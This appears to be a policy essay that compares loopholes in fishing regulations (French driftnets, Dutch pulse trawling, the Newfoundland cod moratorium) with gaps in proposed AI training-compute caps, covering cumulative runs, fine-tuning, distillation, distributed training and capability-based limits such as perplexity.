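France cited national studies of how the net worked to argue that the thonaille's floats and anchor made it catch fish by using the movement of the waves at certain times of day, whereas a true driftnet drifts with the wind. The judges accepted that Community law had contained no full definition before 2007, so they looked to the ordinary meaning of the word. International bodies had defined driftnets in slightly different ways, but the judges concluded that a driftnet is basically a net that is not fixed to the seabed and moves freely with the sea. It made little difference whether currents or waves moved the net, and the thonaille did drift, though perhaps less than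 other nets.

France then argued that even if the thonaille was a driftnet now, nobody could have treated it as one before the 2007 definition, so there had been no ban for French inspectors to enforce. The court rejected this too. In the second case it held that the definition came largely from existing international texts and had not widened the ban.

The ruling works against other small modifications because it depends on how a net behaves in the water, regardless of the accessories attached to it. The judges could rule this way because "driftnet" already had an ordinary meaning, which a newly invented legal term would not have. The judgment came almost six years after the Commission first raised the matter with France in July 2003.

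The French government accepted the result. In August 2009 it told a member of parliament, in a reply printed in the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 45293*, that every species worth catching with a driftnet was already on the banned list, apart from a few small fish such as sardines. It therefore planned to ban even short driftnets in the Mediterranean if their mesh was wider than 50 millimetres. Tuna and swordfish cannot be caught with a finer mesh, so inspectors could measure the mesh and would no longer need to establish what the crew intended to catch.

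Caddell mentions variants that crews made elsewhere, including an Italian net called the *ferrettara* and a Polish "semi-driftnet" for salmon. But much of the Italian fleet broke the rules outright, and a better definition did nothing to stop that. Some boats in European waters set nets of 8 kilometres or more, and the fine in Italy was about €1,000, far less than a catch could be worth.

### An electric fleet built from exemptions

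Sole is a valuable flatfish that buries itself in the seabed. A traditional beam trawler drags heavy chains along the bottom to chase the fish into the net. A pulse trawler tows electrodes instead, and short electric pulses make the fish cramp so they cannot escape. The EU banned fishing with electricity in the 1980s, but Dutch trawler owners became interested in it again in the 2000s, when fuel was expensive and beam trawling was barely profitable.

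The Netherlands obtained 84 licences in three batches, each on different legal grounds. Rijnsdorp, Boute and colleagues (2020), in *The implications of a transition from tickler chain beam trawl*, list them:

| Exemption | Licences | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 22 | Each country could let 5% of its beam trawlers use pulse gear in part of the North Sea |
| 2010 | 20 | An article of the fishing rules that exempts scientific research |
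| 2014 | 42 | A pilot project on reducing the amount of fish thrown back |

Eventually, 76 vessels switched to pulse gear. They sold their catch like any other trawlers, and the licence holders landed 95% of Dutch sole.

The Dutch government negotiated the extra licences with the European Commission because more owners wanted to switch than the first exemption allowed. Rijnsdorp and colleagues acknowledge that the fleet grew before the research budget did. Their own project on the effects of the pulse gear ran from 2016 to 2020. They describe the result as an "unintended experiment" on a whole fishery, and a useful one, since they did not have to extrapolate from a few test boats. They are right, but nobody had set the number of boats by working out how many a study needed, and Japan's research whaling lost in court over that question. Unlike the whalers, the Dutch fleet had the European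 Commission's cooperation. In a letter to the campaign group Bloom, the European Commission (2019) said that member states could authorise pulse fishing on two separate legal bases, including for pilot projects.

The Dutch had a strong case for the gear itself. Pulse trawlers towed more slowly and without heavy chains, so they burned less fuel and disturbed less of the seabed. *Preliminary assessment of the reduction of the ecological and environmental impacts* (Rijnsdorp, 2018) reported that the gear penetrated 1.8 centimetres into the seabed, compared with 4.0 for chains. The later study found that after switching, the licence holders swept 28% less seabed and caught 27% less unwanted fish, but more undersized sole.

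Even the fuel saving from pulse trawling depended on how it was measured. Rijnsdorp and colleagues estimated that pulse trawling used 37% less fuel than trawling with chains. Per kilogram of fish landed, the saving was only about 20%, because the pulse boats caught less plaice. Measured against the quota for sole, it was 52%, because the pulse boats were better at catching sole. World Fishing reported that Dutch fishing federations preferred a figure of 46%.

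The main biological harm the researchers found was spinal injury in cod. The pulses injured about 36% of the cod in the nets, but cod made up a small part of the catch, and the estimated effect on the North Sea stock was negligible. The Dutch fisheries ministry had commissioned and helped pay for the work, and an international panel of scientists advised on it.

Small-scale fishers in Britain and France said that the pulse fleet had left their grounds barren. Ecological studies of the gear could not settle that complaint, because a method that is gentler on the seabed can still take fish that others would have caught. Good evidence of this came from Belgian trawlers. They caught less sole on weekdays, when Dutch pulse boats fished beside them, and their catches recovered at weekends, when the Dutch were in port.

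The European Parliament voted for a ban in January 2018. A year later, EU negotiators reached a compromise that would end 42 licences in 2019 and let the others continue until 2021, according to FiskerForum's *Pulse licences axed*. But the new law again limited each country to 5% of its beam trawlers, and the two sides disagreed about the fleet total to which the 5% applied. The Dutch minister said the limit was 22 vessels, which implies a fleet of about 440. Bloom (2019) counted 308 beam trawlers in the EU's fleet register and calculated a limit of 15.

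The Commission eventually agreed that the Dutch number was too high. Undercurrent News' *EU confirms current number of Dutch pulse trawl vessels in breach* (2020) reports that the Commission had obtained assurances that no more than 15 pulse trawlers would be in use at any time. Bloom was understandably unhappy with this. A limit on licences had become a limit on boats at sea at once, so 22 licence holders could comply by taking turns.

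Commercial pulse fishing ended on 30 June 2021. The EU ban covered only fishing with electricity, so boat owners could go back to dragging chains, and Bloom (2020) complained that they were already doing so as they lost their licences. The Dutch researchers measured more damage to the seabed from chains than from pulse fishing.

### Cod landed during the cod moratorium

On 2 July 1992, after the stock collapsed, Canada closed the northern cod fishery off Newfoundland and Labrador, which had supported the region for centuries. The catch had peaked at more than 800,000 tonnes in 1968 and was about 240,000 tonnes a year for much of the 1980s, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Stock Assessment of NAFO Divs. 2J3KL Cod*. The government intended the moratorium to last two years, but it lasted 32.

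The moratorium applied to "directed" fishing, meaning fishing aimed at cod. Crews fishing for other species still landed cod as bycatch, which is anything caught besides the target species. In some years residents could catch cod to eat in what Newfoundlanders call the food fishery. From 1995 the fisheries department and the industry also ran "sentinel" surveys, in which fishers caught cod to help scientists track the stock.

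In 1998 the department added an "index" fishery of about 3,000 tonnes for small inshore boats. It gave scientists more data but was also a commercial fishery, and its limit for 1999 was 9,000 tonnes. The government closed it in 2003 after the stock failed to recover. Inshore fishing resumed three years later under the name "stewardship fishery". The Independent's *Cod and the Fishery* describes this as a limited seasonal commercial fishery with gear restrictions and close monitoring of landings. By 2023 its limit was about 13,000 tonnes a year, and the moratorium was still officially in force.

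That was only about 5% of the usual catch in the 1980s, so the moratorium did stop most of the fishing. It stopped the big offshore trawlers from catching cod, except as bycatch. But nobody knows exactly how much cod people took, because the official figures covered some kinds of catch much better than others. A later edition of Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Stock Assessment of NAFO Divs. 2J3KL Cod* had direct estimates of the recreational catch for just four of the previous 17 years. The department suggested licences and tags for the food fishery in 2016 but went ahead without them in 2017, according to Memorial University Libraries' *Management of the Northern Cod Fishery*.

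### One haul, several totals

Landing records also leave out the fish that crews throw back, known as discards. Suppose a trawler is fishing for flounder during a cod moratorium and hauls up 1,000 kilograms of fish:

| Fish | Kept and landed | Thrown back | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flounder | 600 kg | 100 kg | 700 kg |
| Cod | 120 kg | 80 kg | 200 kg |
| Other species | 0 kg | 100 kg | 100 kg |
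| All fish | 720 kg | 280 kg | 1,000 kg |

The landed catch is 720 kilograms and the discards are 280. The bycatch, which is all the cod and the other species, is 300. Bycatch and discards overlap only partly, because the crew kept some of the cod and threw back some of the flounder. Adding the two would count 180 kilograms twice.

For the cod alone, the directed catch is zero, the landed catch is 120 kilograms and the total catch is 200. If a quarter of the discarded cod survive, the crew has killed 180 kilograms of cod while fully complying with a ban on directed fishing. A limit on landings might not help, because the crew could meet it by throwing more dead cod overboard. The EU has tried to address this by requiring crews to land most of the fish they catch, and the last 42 pulse licences were supposed to help crews prepare for that rule. Someone setting a limit on AI training would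 likewise have to decide which computation to count.

### Why the cod were slow to return

Fishing caused most of the collapse, but it is less clear how much the continued catches delayed the recovery. *Fishing under low productivity conditions is further delaying recovery* (Shelton et al., 2006) found that cod stocks in the north-west Atlantic had mostly failed to recover at the predicted rates despite more than a decade of severe restrictions. It attributed this partly to the remaining fishing.

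The argument depends on how fast a stock can grow. Without fishing, a stock of 100,000 tonnes that grows by 5% a year gains 5,000 tonnes in a year. A catch of 5,000 tonnes removes that entire gain, even though it would have been trivial when the stock was healthy. If poor conditions reduce growth to 2%, the same catch makes the stock shrink.

Fishing was one of several possible causes. Jeffrey Hutchings's *The Overfishing of Canadian Atlantic Cod* attributed the lack of recovery to different factors in different stocks, including targeted fishing, bycatch and cod maturing younger and smaller. At least one stock was in danger because so many cod were dying of natural causes. Capelin, a small fish that northern cod eat, had also become scarce. With so much changing at once, nobody can say how many years earlier the cod stock would have recovered under a complete ban.

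Later events did not settle the question. After research published in 2015 suggested that the stock might be recovering, the government raised the stewardship quotas. The stock then fell by as much as 30% between 2017 and 2018, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Cod Moratorium of 1992*. The timing suggests that the higher quotas may have contributed, but a fishery of this size is unlikely to have caused so large a drop in one year by itself.

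### The 2024 reopening

Canada classifies fish stocks as critical, cautious or healthy, and northern cod had been in the critical zone since 1992. In 2023 government scientists revised their model to include older data, which put the boundary of the critical zone at a much smaller stock. The cod were now probably in the cautious zone, but Oceans North's *New Science for Depleted Northern Cod Stock Highlights Importance of Evidence-Based Management* (2023) noted that the estimate of the stock's size had hardly changed. The conservation group supported the revision and still put the chance that the stock was in the critical zone at 29%. Using more data was reasonable, but it improved the stock's official status without an increase in the number of fish.

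On 26 June 2024 the government ended the moratorium and set a catch limit of 18,000 tonnes for Canadian fishers, only about 5,000 tonnes more than the stewardship fishery had been allowed. The change in legal status mattered more because, as Oceans North's *Northern Cod Decision Repeats Mistakes of the Past* (2024) objected, it let large Canadian and European trawlers back in. The government had promised that only inshore and Indigenous fishers could fish for cod until the limit passed 115,000 tonnes. SeafoodSource's *Canada reopens Northern cod fishery after 32-year moratorium* reports that the government still gave 1,080 tonnes to the Canadian offshore fleet.

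So far the stock has not collapsed again. In 2026 the government announced that northern cod had entered the healthy zone for the first time since 1992, and raised the catch limit from 38,000 to 59,000 tonnes, according to ECO Magazine's *Northern Cod Enters Healthy Zone for First Time Since 1992 Moratorium*. Scientists also tag some cod and ask fishers to send back the tags. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) says that returns had not risen with the larger catches as expected. That could mean that there are more cod in the sea, or that fewer fishers are returning the tags.

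## What counts as one AI training run

Suppose governments ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, the arithmetic operations that measure a run's size. A company plans a model with 10 billion parameters and will train it on 15 trillion tokens of text. The usual estimate multiplies the two figures together and then by six:

6 × 10¹⁰ × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²³ FLOP

The run is legal, with 10% to spare. Over the next year the company trains the same model ten more times, each time on another 1.5 trillion tokens. Each later run takes 9 × 10²² FLOP, less than a tenth of the cap, but the total is now

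9 × 10²³ + 10 × (9 × 10²²) = 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

or nearly twice the limit. No single run broke it.

The 1976 treaty on civil nuclear explosions dealt with a similar problem by treating charges that explode close together as one group. Closeness in time or place would be a poor test for training runs, because a company can wait a month or use another data centre. Shared parameters are a better test, since each later run starts from the parameters that earlier runs produced. A rule could add up all the computation behind one set of parameters, however many runs it took. Under that rule, the second of the ten later runs would have broken the cap.

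Most published figures don't add runs together this way. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a law and technology journal, there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, leaving out earlier test runs and all post-training. By that convention, the company's model would stay at 9 × 10²³ FLOP no matter how much more training it received.

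Separate runs may also become less common. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses continuous training. In this approach, a company keeps updating a model, and the computation accumulates with no clear start or end. A limit on each run would then have no definite run to apply to.

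### How accurate the estimate is

The factor of six arises because passing one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working back through the model to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Erben and colleagues compared the formula with a more detailed calculation for Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B, and the results differed by only 6%.

The other method, estimating from the hardware, has to allow for chips usually running at only 20% to 60% of their top speed when training language models. In the study's 23 comparisons of the two methods, the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. If the hardware figure for the company's first run were 1.4 times the formula's, it would be 1.26 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the run would be legal by the formula but illegal by the hardware estimate. The study recommends taking the geometric mean of the two,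 which here is about 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just over the cap.

A discrepancy of this size does little harm when a threshold only decides who must file a report. It matters more under a ban, because companies will plan runs as close to the limit as they can.

Developers can also change the kind of operations a run uses. Chips work faster when they calculate with fewer digits, and the resulting models are nearly as good. An experimental design called BitNet goes furthest, replacing most multiplications with simpler steps. Erben and colleagues suggest that the factor of six could fall to as little as 0.16 for such a model, which would cut the company's first run from 9 × 10²³ to 2.4 × 10²² FLOP. But they based this estimate on energy savings, and a run can use less electricity without doing fewer operations.

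A draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has a stricter rule. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would count operations either as performed or converted to a standard 16-bit format, whichever gives the higher total. This would remove most of the benefit of switching number formats to stay under a limit.

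### Fine-tuning

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) analyses four ways to make a model more capable without crossing a compute threshold. The paper covers the EU's AI Act and President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump has since revoked the order, but a cap on training could have the same gaps.

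The simplest is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on selected material. The order did not say whether this counted. A developer could therefore have stopped training below the threshold, fine-tuned the model heavily on general data and ended up with roughly what a single larger run would have produced.

Counting all fine-tuning would close the gap but involve a great many people. By the end of 2024, Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone. Most fine-tuning takes less than 1% of the computation used to train the original model. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore propose counting fine-tuning only when it uses more than 15% of the original training computation, "in one instance or in the aggregate".

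They get this figure from a well-known study of how a model's errors fall as training grows. Chance variation in the error was about 1%, so they take a fall of 2% as the smallest that clearly shows an improvement. By the study's formula, that takes

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the original computation, or 14.4% more, which they round up to 15%. The words "in the aggregate" are essential. Each of the ten later runs in the example is only 10% of the first one, so none would count by itself, but two together would.

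The proposal would place little burden on small developers. Training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP cost around $100 million, and 15% of that is about $15 million, more than a hobbyist or a university department is likely to spend.

The weakness of the 15% threshold is that it marks roughly where a general improvement becomes detectable, while a particular skill can improve with far less extra training. Erben and colleagues cite a small model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% of the original computation. A developer could make several such improvements before reaching 15%. A 2% threshold would catch them, but it would also catch much more of the routine fine-tuning that the proposal is meant to spare.

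### Distillation and other reuse of models

Pistillo and Villalobos group distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, with two related techniques. Kickstarting uses trained systems to teach a new one a task, and the new system may outperform its teachers. Reincarnation uses an earlier system to speed up the next one's trial-and-error learning. In each case, the new model's count toward the threshold starts at zero, even though the model benefits from computation already used on the older one.

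In one experiment, a kickstarted system needed about a tenth as many steps to match one trained from scratch. Reincarnation has cut computation by a factor of 10 to 15 when the goal was to match an earlier system, and by a factor of 2 to 5 when the goal was to surpass it.

One proposed fix is to regulate the new model whenever its teacher was above the threshold, even if the developer never released the teacher. The other is to divide the threshold by ten for any model made with these techniques. This would have lowered the American threshold to 10²⁵ and would lower the European one to 10²⁴.

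Pistillo and Villalobos expected regulators to be able to manage the extra work, since fewer than 40 organisations had developed models above 10²⁴ FLOP at the end of 2024. They acknowledge that the number could grow quickly because distillation is cheap. A team of six, for example, made Orca, which learned from OpenAI's GPT-4 and ChatGPT. The factor of ten also exceeds the savings in the experiments they chart, where the best distilled models saved 60% of the computation, a factor of 2.5. A developer with that saving would face a threshold four times too strict.

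Under a pause, the teachers would mostly be existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. A ban on learning from these models would be hard to enforce, because an auditor can't easily tell whether a dataset contains text that a model wrote, let alone which model.

### Model expansion

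A developer can also add new parameters to a trained model and then train the larger version, which learns faster than a new model of the same size because part of it is already trained. If a rule treats the original training and the expansion as separate runs, each can be legal even though their total is above the threshold. A cumulative count solves this problem, as it does for the eleven runs.

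A cumulative count doesn't capture the computation that expanding a model saves. In the experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos collected, expansion saved between 20% and 76% of the computation. They suggest lowering the American threshold from 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁵ for expanded models, or to 2 × 10²⁵ to allow for the largest savings.

With such a wide range, any single figure will be wrong for many developers. A developer who saves 20% needs 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match a model trained from scratch with 10²⁶, but under the cautious version the rule would apply at a quarter of that. There is also little evidence at the scale that matters, because many of the experiments used small models such as BERT and GPT-2. Pistillo and Villalobos say that the experiments were not designed to measure these savings and that better estimates need more research.

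### Inference

Extra computation while a model is answering (inference), which a training threshold does not count, can partly replace computation during training. For example, the model might make many attempts at a problem and select the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the efficient amount of computation on each request can be worth about 100 times more training. For mathematics and programming, 100,000 to a million times more inference can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training.

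Their fix is to convert the excess into an equivalent amount of training compute and add it to the total. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might efficiently use about 10¹¹ FLOP per request. If its developer raised that to 10¹⁴ FLOP, the model would count as one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP.

The developer has to pay for the extra computation on every request, which partly limits this gap. The method is poorly suited to serving millions of customers, but a company might still pay for it on a small number of valuable tasks, including its own research. The fix would also be hard to administer. The amount of inference can change from one request to the next, so nobody can calculate a final total when training ends, and regulators would have to watch hundreds of smaller models.

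Erben and colleagues exclude inference that happens after the developer has finished the model, but they count inference that forms part of training. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to choose each move and 10¹¹ to learn from it. Counting just the learning step would have missed more than 99% of the computation.

With any of these corrections, an inspector can no longer work out the total from the hardware alone. To apply a discount for distillation or expansion, the inspector has to know the method, which companies often keep secret. Hardware records also don't show how much of the total each technique used.

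### What existing laws add together

The European Union, California and New York all use training compute to decide which models or developers have extra duties. None of them bans training above its threshold, so a company gains less by staying below the threshold than it would under a pause.

The AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its "cumulative" computation exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft. According to an explanatory passage, the total includes work intended to improve the model "prior to deployment", such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training data produced by AI models). All eleven runs in the example would count if they took place before release. The wording is less clear about training that continues after customers have started using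 the model.

In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) published guidelines on the law, with an annex on training compute. They treat a model as general-purpose if it meets a much lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, images or video. The draft had proposed 10²², according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final versions. Developers may estimate training compute from their chip use or the model's design, as BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* explains. They must notify the Commission within two weeks when a model reaches 10²⁵ FLOP or they expect it to, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

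The guidelines also address distillation, which the law does not mention. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a distilled model's total compute includes the training of the original model. If a developer trains a model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP and distils it into a smaller one with 2 × 10²² FLOP, the smaller model is above the 10²³ threshold because the larger model's compute counts towards its total.

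Erben and colleagues would count less. They would include a computation only if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. They would count the teacher's inference during distillation but not the teacher's own training. They would also leave out reusable synthetic data, although they acknowledge that the AI Act's explanatory passage lists it.

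There are practical reasons not to count the computation used to generate training data. A developer might generate ten answers and keep the best one, or generate a hundred, so the same piece of data can take very different amounts of computation to produce. One popular dataset drew on 17 models, many of whose developers had not disclosed how much computation they used. The Commission's approach to distillation is harder to evade, but a developer who distils someone else's closed model may have no way of knowing how much computation to add.

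Some of the study's other simplifications would be risky in a ban. Developers could leave techniques out of their detailed reports if these together made up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asked about them. If a developer combined ten models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP each into one larger model, the study would count only the largest figure, 10²⁵, instead of the sum, 10²⁶. It accepts that developers could hide computation this way and says regulators might need to reconsider this rule if they did. Regulators overseeing reporting duties may have time to wait and see, but under a pause the more capable model would already exist by the time they changed the rule.

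California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. This rule is better than the one in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have counted fine-tuning only if the original model was already above 10²⁶, so a developer who started below that level could have added as much fine-tuning as it liked.

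New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. It separately covered models distilled from one of these at a cost of over $5 million. This rule did not require an estimate of how much computation distillation saves. The state later amended the law to bring it closer to California's.

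| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | What it adds together |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and guidelines | 10²³ for general-purpose models, 10²⁵ for extra duties | Work before release that is intended to improve the model, plus the original model's training if the model is distilled |
| Erben and colleagues | Recommend raising 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ | Computation that updates the final model or depends on its current state |
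| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | The original run and later material modifications |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 10²⁶ and $100 million | Training of the model, with a separate rule for distilled models |
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10²⁴ for training, 10²³ for post-training | Each run separately |

### The draft treaty's three limits

MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, is the only one of these that would stop training. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP. The second limit also applies to further training of models that already exist when the treaty takes effect. Without that limit, developers could use up to 10²⁴ FLOP to improve models that are already more capable than any the treaty would allow them to build.

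The company in the example would comply with both limits, because its first run, at 9 × 10²³, is below 10²⁴ and each later run, at 9 × 10²², is below 10²³. The articles that define and limit training contain no rule for adding successive runs together. A government could still argue that eleven planned runs form one process, since the draft defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters".

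The draft's third limit provides another safeguard by requiring advance approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors for any run above 10²² FLOP. Either side can refuse. The inspectors would see all eleven runs and could stop the series, but this depends on their judgment, and the company could reply that every run was within the limits. It could not make that argument if the draft included a sentence adding up all the training behind one set of parameters.

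Runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval, so the treaty limits the hardware available for them. AI chips with more combined capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) must be in a declared, monitored facility. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to complete 10²² FLOP and two years for 10²⁴. An unmonitored site can therefore do only about 5 × 10²³ FLOP of training a year, however its owner divides the work into runs.

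### Proposed bans differ by a factor of 1,000

In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four concentrated on verification and gave no threshold. The others were the MIRI draft and proposals by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre, all from 2025:

| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licensing or monitoring above |
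|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | No figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |

The example model's runs total 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would exceed the MIRI limit if they all counted together. Its total would have to be more than 500 times larger to reach the two highest limits. Only the MIRI draft has a separate numerical limit for post-training.

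Part of the disagreement comes from uncertainty about which models would be dangerous. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous, so they chose a low limit to leave a margin for error. They would rather limit capability directly but say that nobody can reliably predict it before training.

Miotti and colleagues also limit processing speed to 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, and Aguirre limits it to 10²⁰. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take more than three years at the lower speed and about four months at the higher one. Like the 16-chip rule, a speed limit restricts how much training is possible in a year, even if the rules about separate runs are weak.

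### The same capability from less computation

A fixed threshold becomes more permissive over time because developers find better methods and data. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research in which algorithmic progress has the same effect as doubling computation every nine months, or multiplying it by about 2.5 each year. At these rates, after three years under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer could train a model as capable as one that would have needed between 1.6 × 10²⁵ and 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start.

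Progress is uneven. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of normal progress. A regulator who lowered the threshold on a fixed schedule could still fall behind after a discovery like that.

To solve this problem, an early draft of SB 1047 would also have covered any model that a developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. That wording would have kept pace with better algorithms, but it required developers to forecast a model's performance, and the legislature dropped it from the final bill.

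The MIRI draft would restrict research into better algorithms and let the treaty's technical body change the thresholds. In an urgent case, the body's director could change them immediately for 30 days. After that, the governments on the treaty's executive council, at first only the United States and China, would have to approve the change.

Erben and colleagues recommend moving the EU's threshold in the opposite direction, from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, because a regulator can examine only so many models and should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced. Raising the threshold as the largest models grow makes sense for a regulator that wants to watch the frontier. A pause is supposed to keep everyone below a certain level of capability, so its threshold has to fall as less computation is needed to reach that level. Lawmakers who copied a figure from a reporting law into a pause would probably set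 the threshold too high and then adjust it in the wrong direction.

### Training spread over many small sites

A limit on cluster size encourages the use of many small clusters. The MIRI draft addresses this by applying its 16-chip limit to chips in one place, to chips with a combined connection faster than 25 gigabits per second, and to chips "networked to perform workloads together". That speed is well above an ordinary home connection's, so hobbyists should not break the rule by accident. Under the last condition, secretly training one model across many small sites would violate the treaty rather than exploit a loophole in it.

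It is difficult to prove that several small sites are part of one training run. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) points out that an inspector who found one site would see a legal number of chips, and its owner could deny any connection with the others. In April 2026 MIRI therefore amended the definition so that a cluster needs monitoring if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s, even if their combined speed is below the limit. Some chips have much more memory than an H100 for the same speed, so fewer of them can now be kept together outside monitored facilities.

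MIRI estimates that this nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and forces evaders to use five times as many sites. These figures are rough because they come from a simulation that extends published experiments to scales nobody has tried. Doubling the cost might not deter a government. The number of sites probably matters more, because MIRI expects such an operation to need tens of thousands of them. Technicians would have to visit each site, and any technician could report the operation.

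Whistleblowers would be important because small sites are hard to find from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can usually find a data centre with the capacity of 10,000 H100s, mainly from its cooling equipment, unless someone hides it. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and a whole installation of 100 fits in a 12-metre container. They also estimate that on the order of a million AI chips worldwide may have owners whom researchers cannot identify from public information.

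Better algorithms would weaken this protection too. If the computation needed for a dangerous model falls by a factor of three each year, and the number of sites needed falls with it, evaders would need only the original number of sites again after about a year and a half. MIRI's amendment would stay effective for longer only if the treaty's restrictions on research slowed algorithmic progress.

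## What counts as a jump in AI capability

A cap on training computation becomes less effective as training methods improve. A pause can instead limit the finished model's abilities. The Future of Life Institute proposed this in March 2023, in an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the strongest public model, earlier that month. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no leading company paused.

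A company that wanted to comply with the 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" would have struggled to work out which training runs to stop. The letter called for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 but gave no way to compare the power of two models. Companies couldn't compare by size or training computation because OpenAI had kept both secret for GPT-4. They also couldn't test a model before deciding whether to train it. The signers wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" but named nobody to rule on doubtful cases.

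Researchers can forecast capabilities to some extent. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of predicting how AI agents will score on tests. Some predict the score directly from computation or release date, and others first predict a general measure of ability, but all extrapolate from earlier models. A company that has found a better training method expects to beat that trend, and outsiders may not know about the method. The letter's wording therefore had the same weakness as a rule about "reasonably anticipated" results in virus research.

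Later measurements show how long the doubt could have lasted. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. The original GPT-4 scores 125.8, with an uncertainty range of 114.6 to 132.7. OpenAI's updated GPT-4 of June 2023 scores 121.9, so the model the letter used for comparison had two possible scores. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, released about a year after GPT-4, scores 126.6. The first model whose whole range is above GPT-4's is OpenAI's o1 from December 2024, 21 months after the letter. Overlapping ranges don't prove that two models are equally capable, but a judge relying on this index would have had trouble proving a breach before then.

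The newer term "pacing" has not solved the problem. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complained on 18 November that "no one knows what that means", and OpenAI proposed a number four days later.

### Perplexity as a limit

The proposal came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that AI developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of these probabilities:

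(1/2 × 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/8)^(−1/4) = 256^(1/4) = 4

The model had a perplexity of 4, which means that on average it was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Engineers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which here is about 1.39. A lower loss is better, and pre-training works by reducing it.

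OpenAI measures log-perplexity on its internal source code, as KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, a level Pachocki associates with fluent conversation. GPT-4 scored about 0.91. A later model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70.

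Pachocki suggested that companies agree on common limits. Kaplan, his counterpart at Anthropic, summarizes the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a certain milestone. The limits would use loss together with other measurements.

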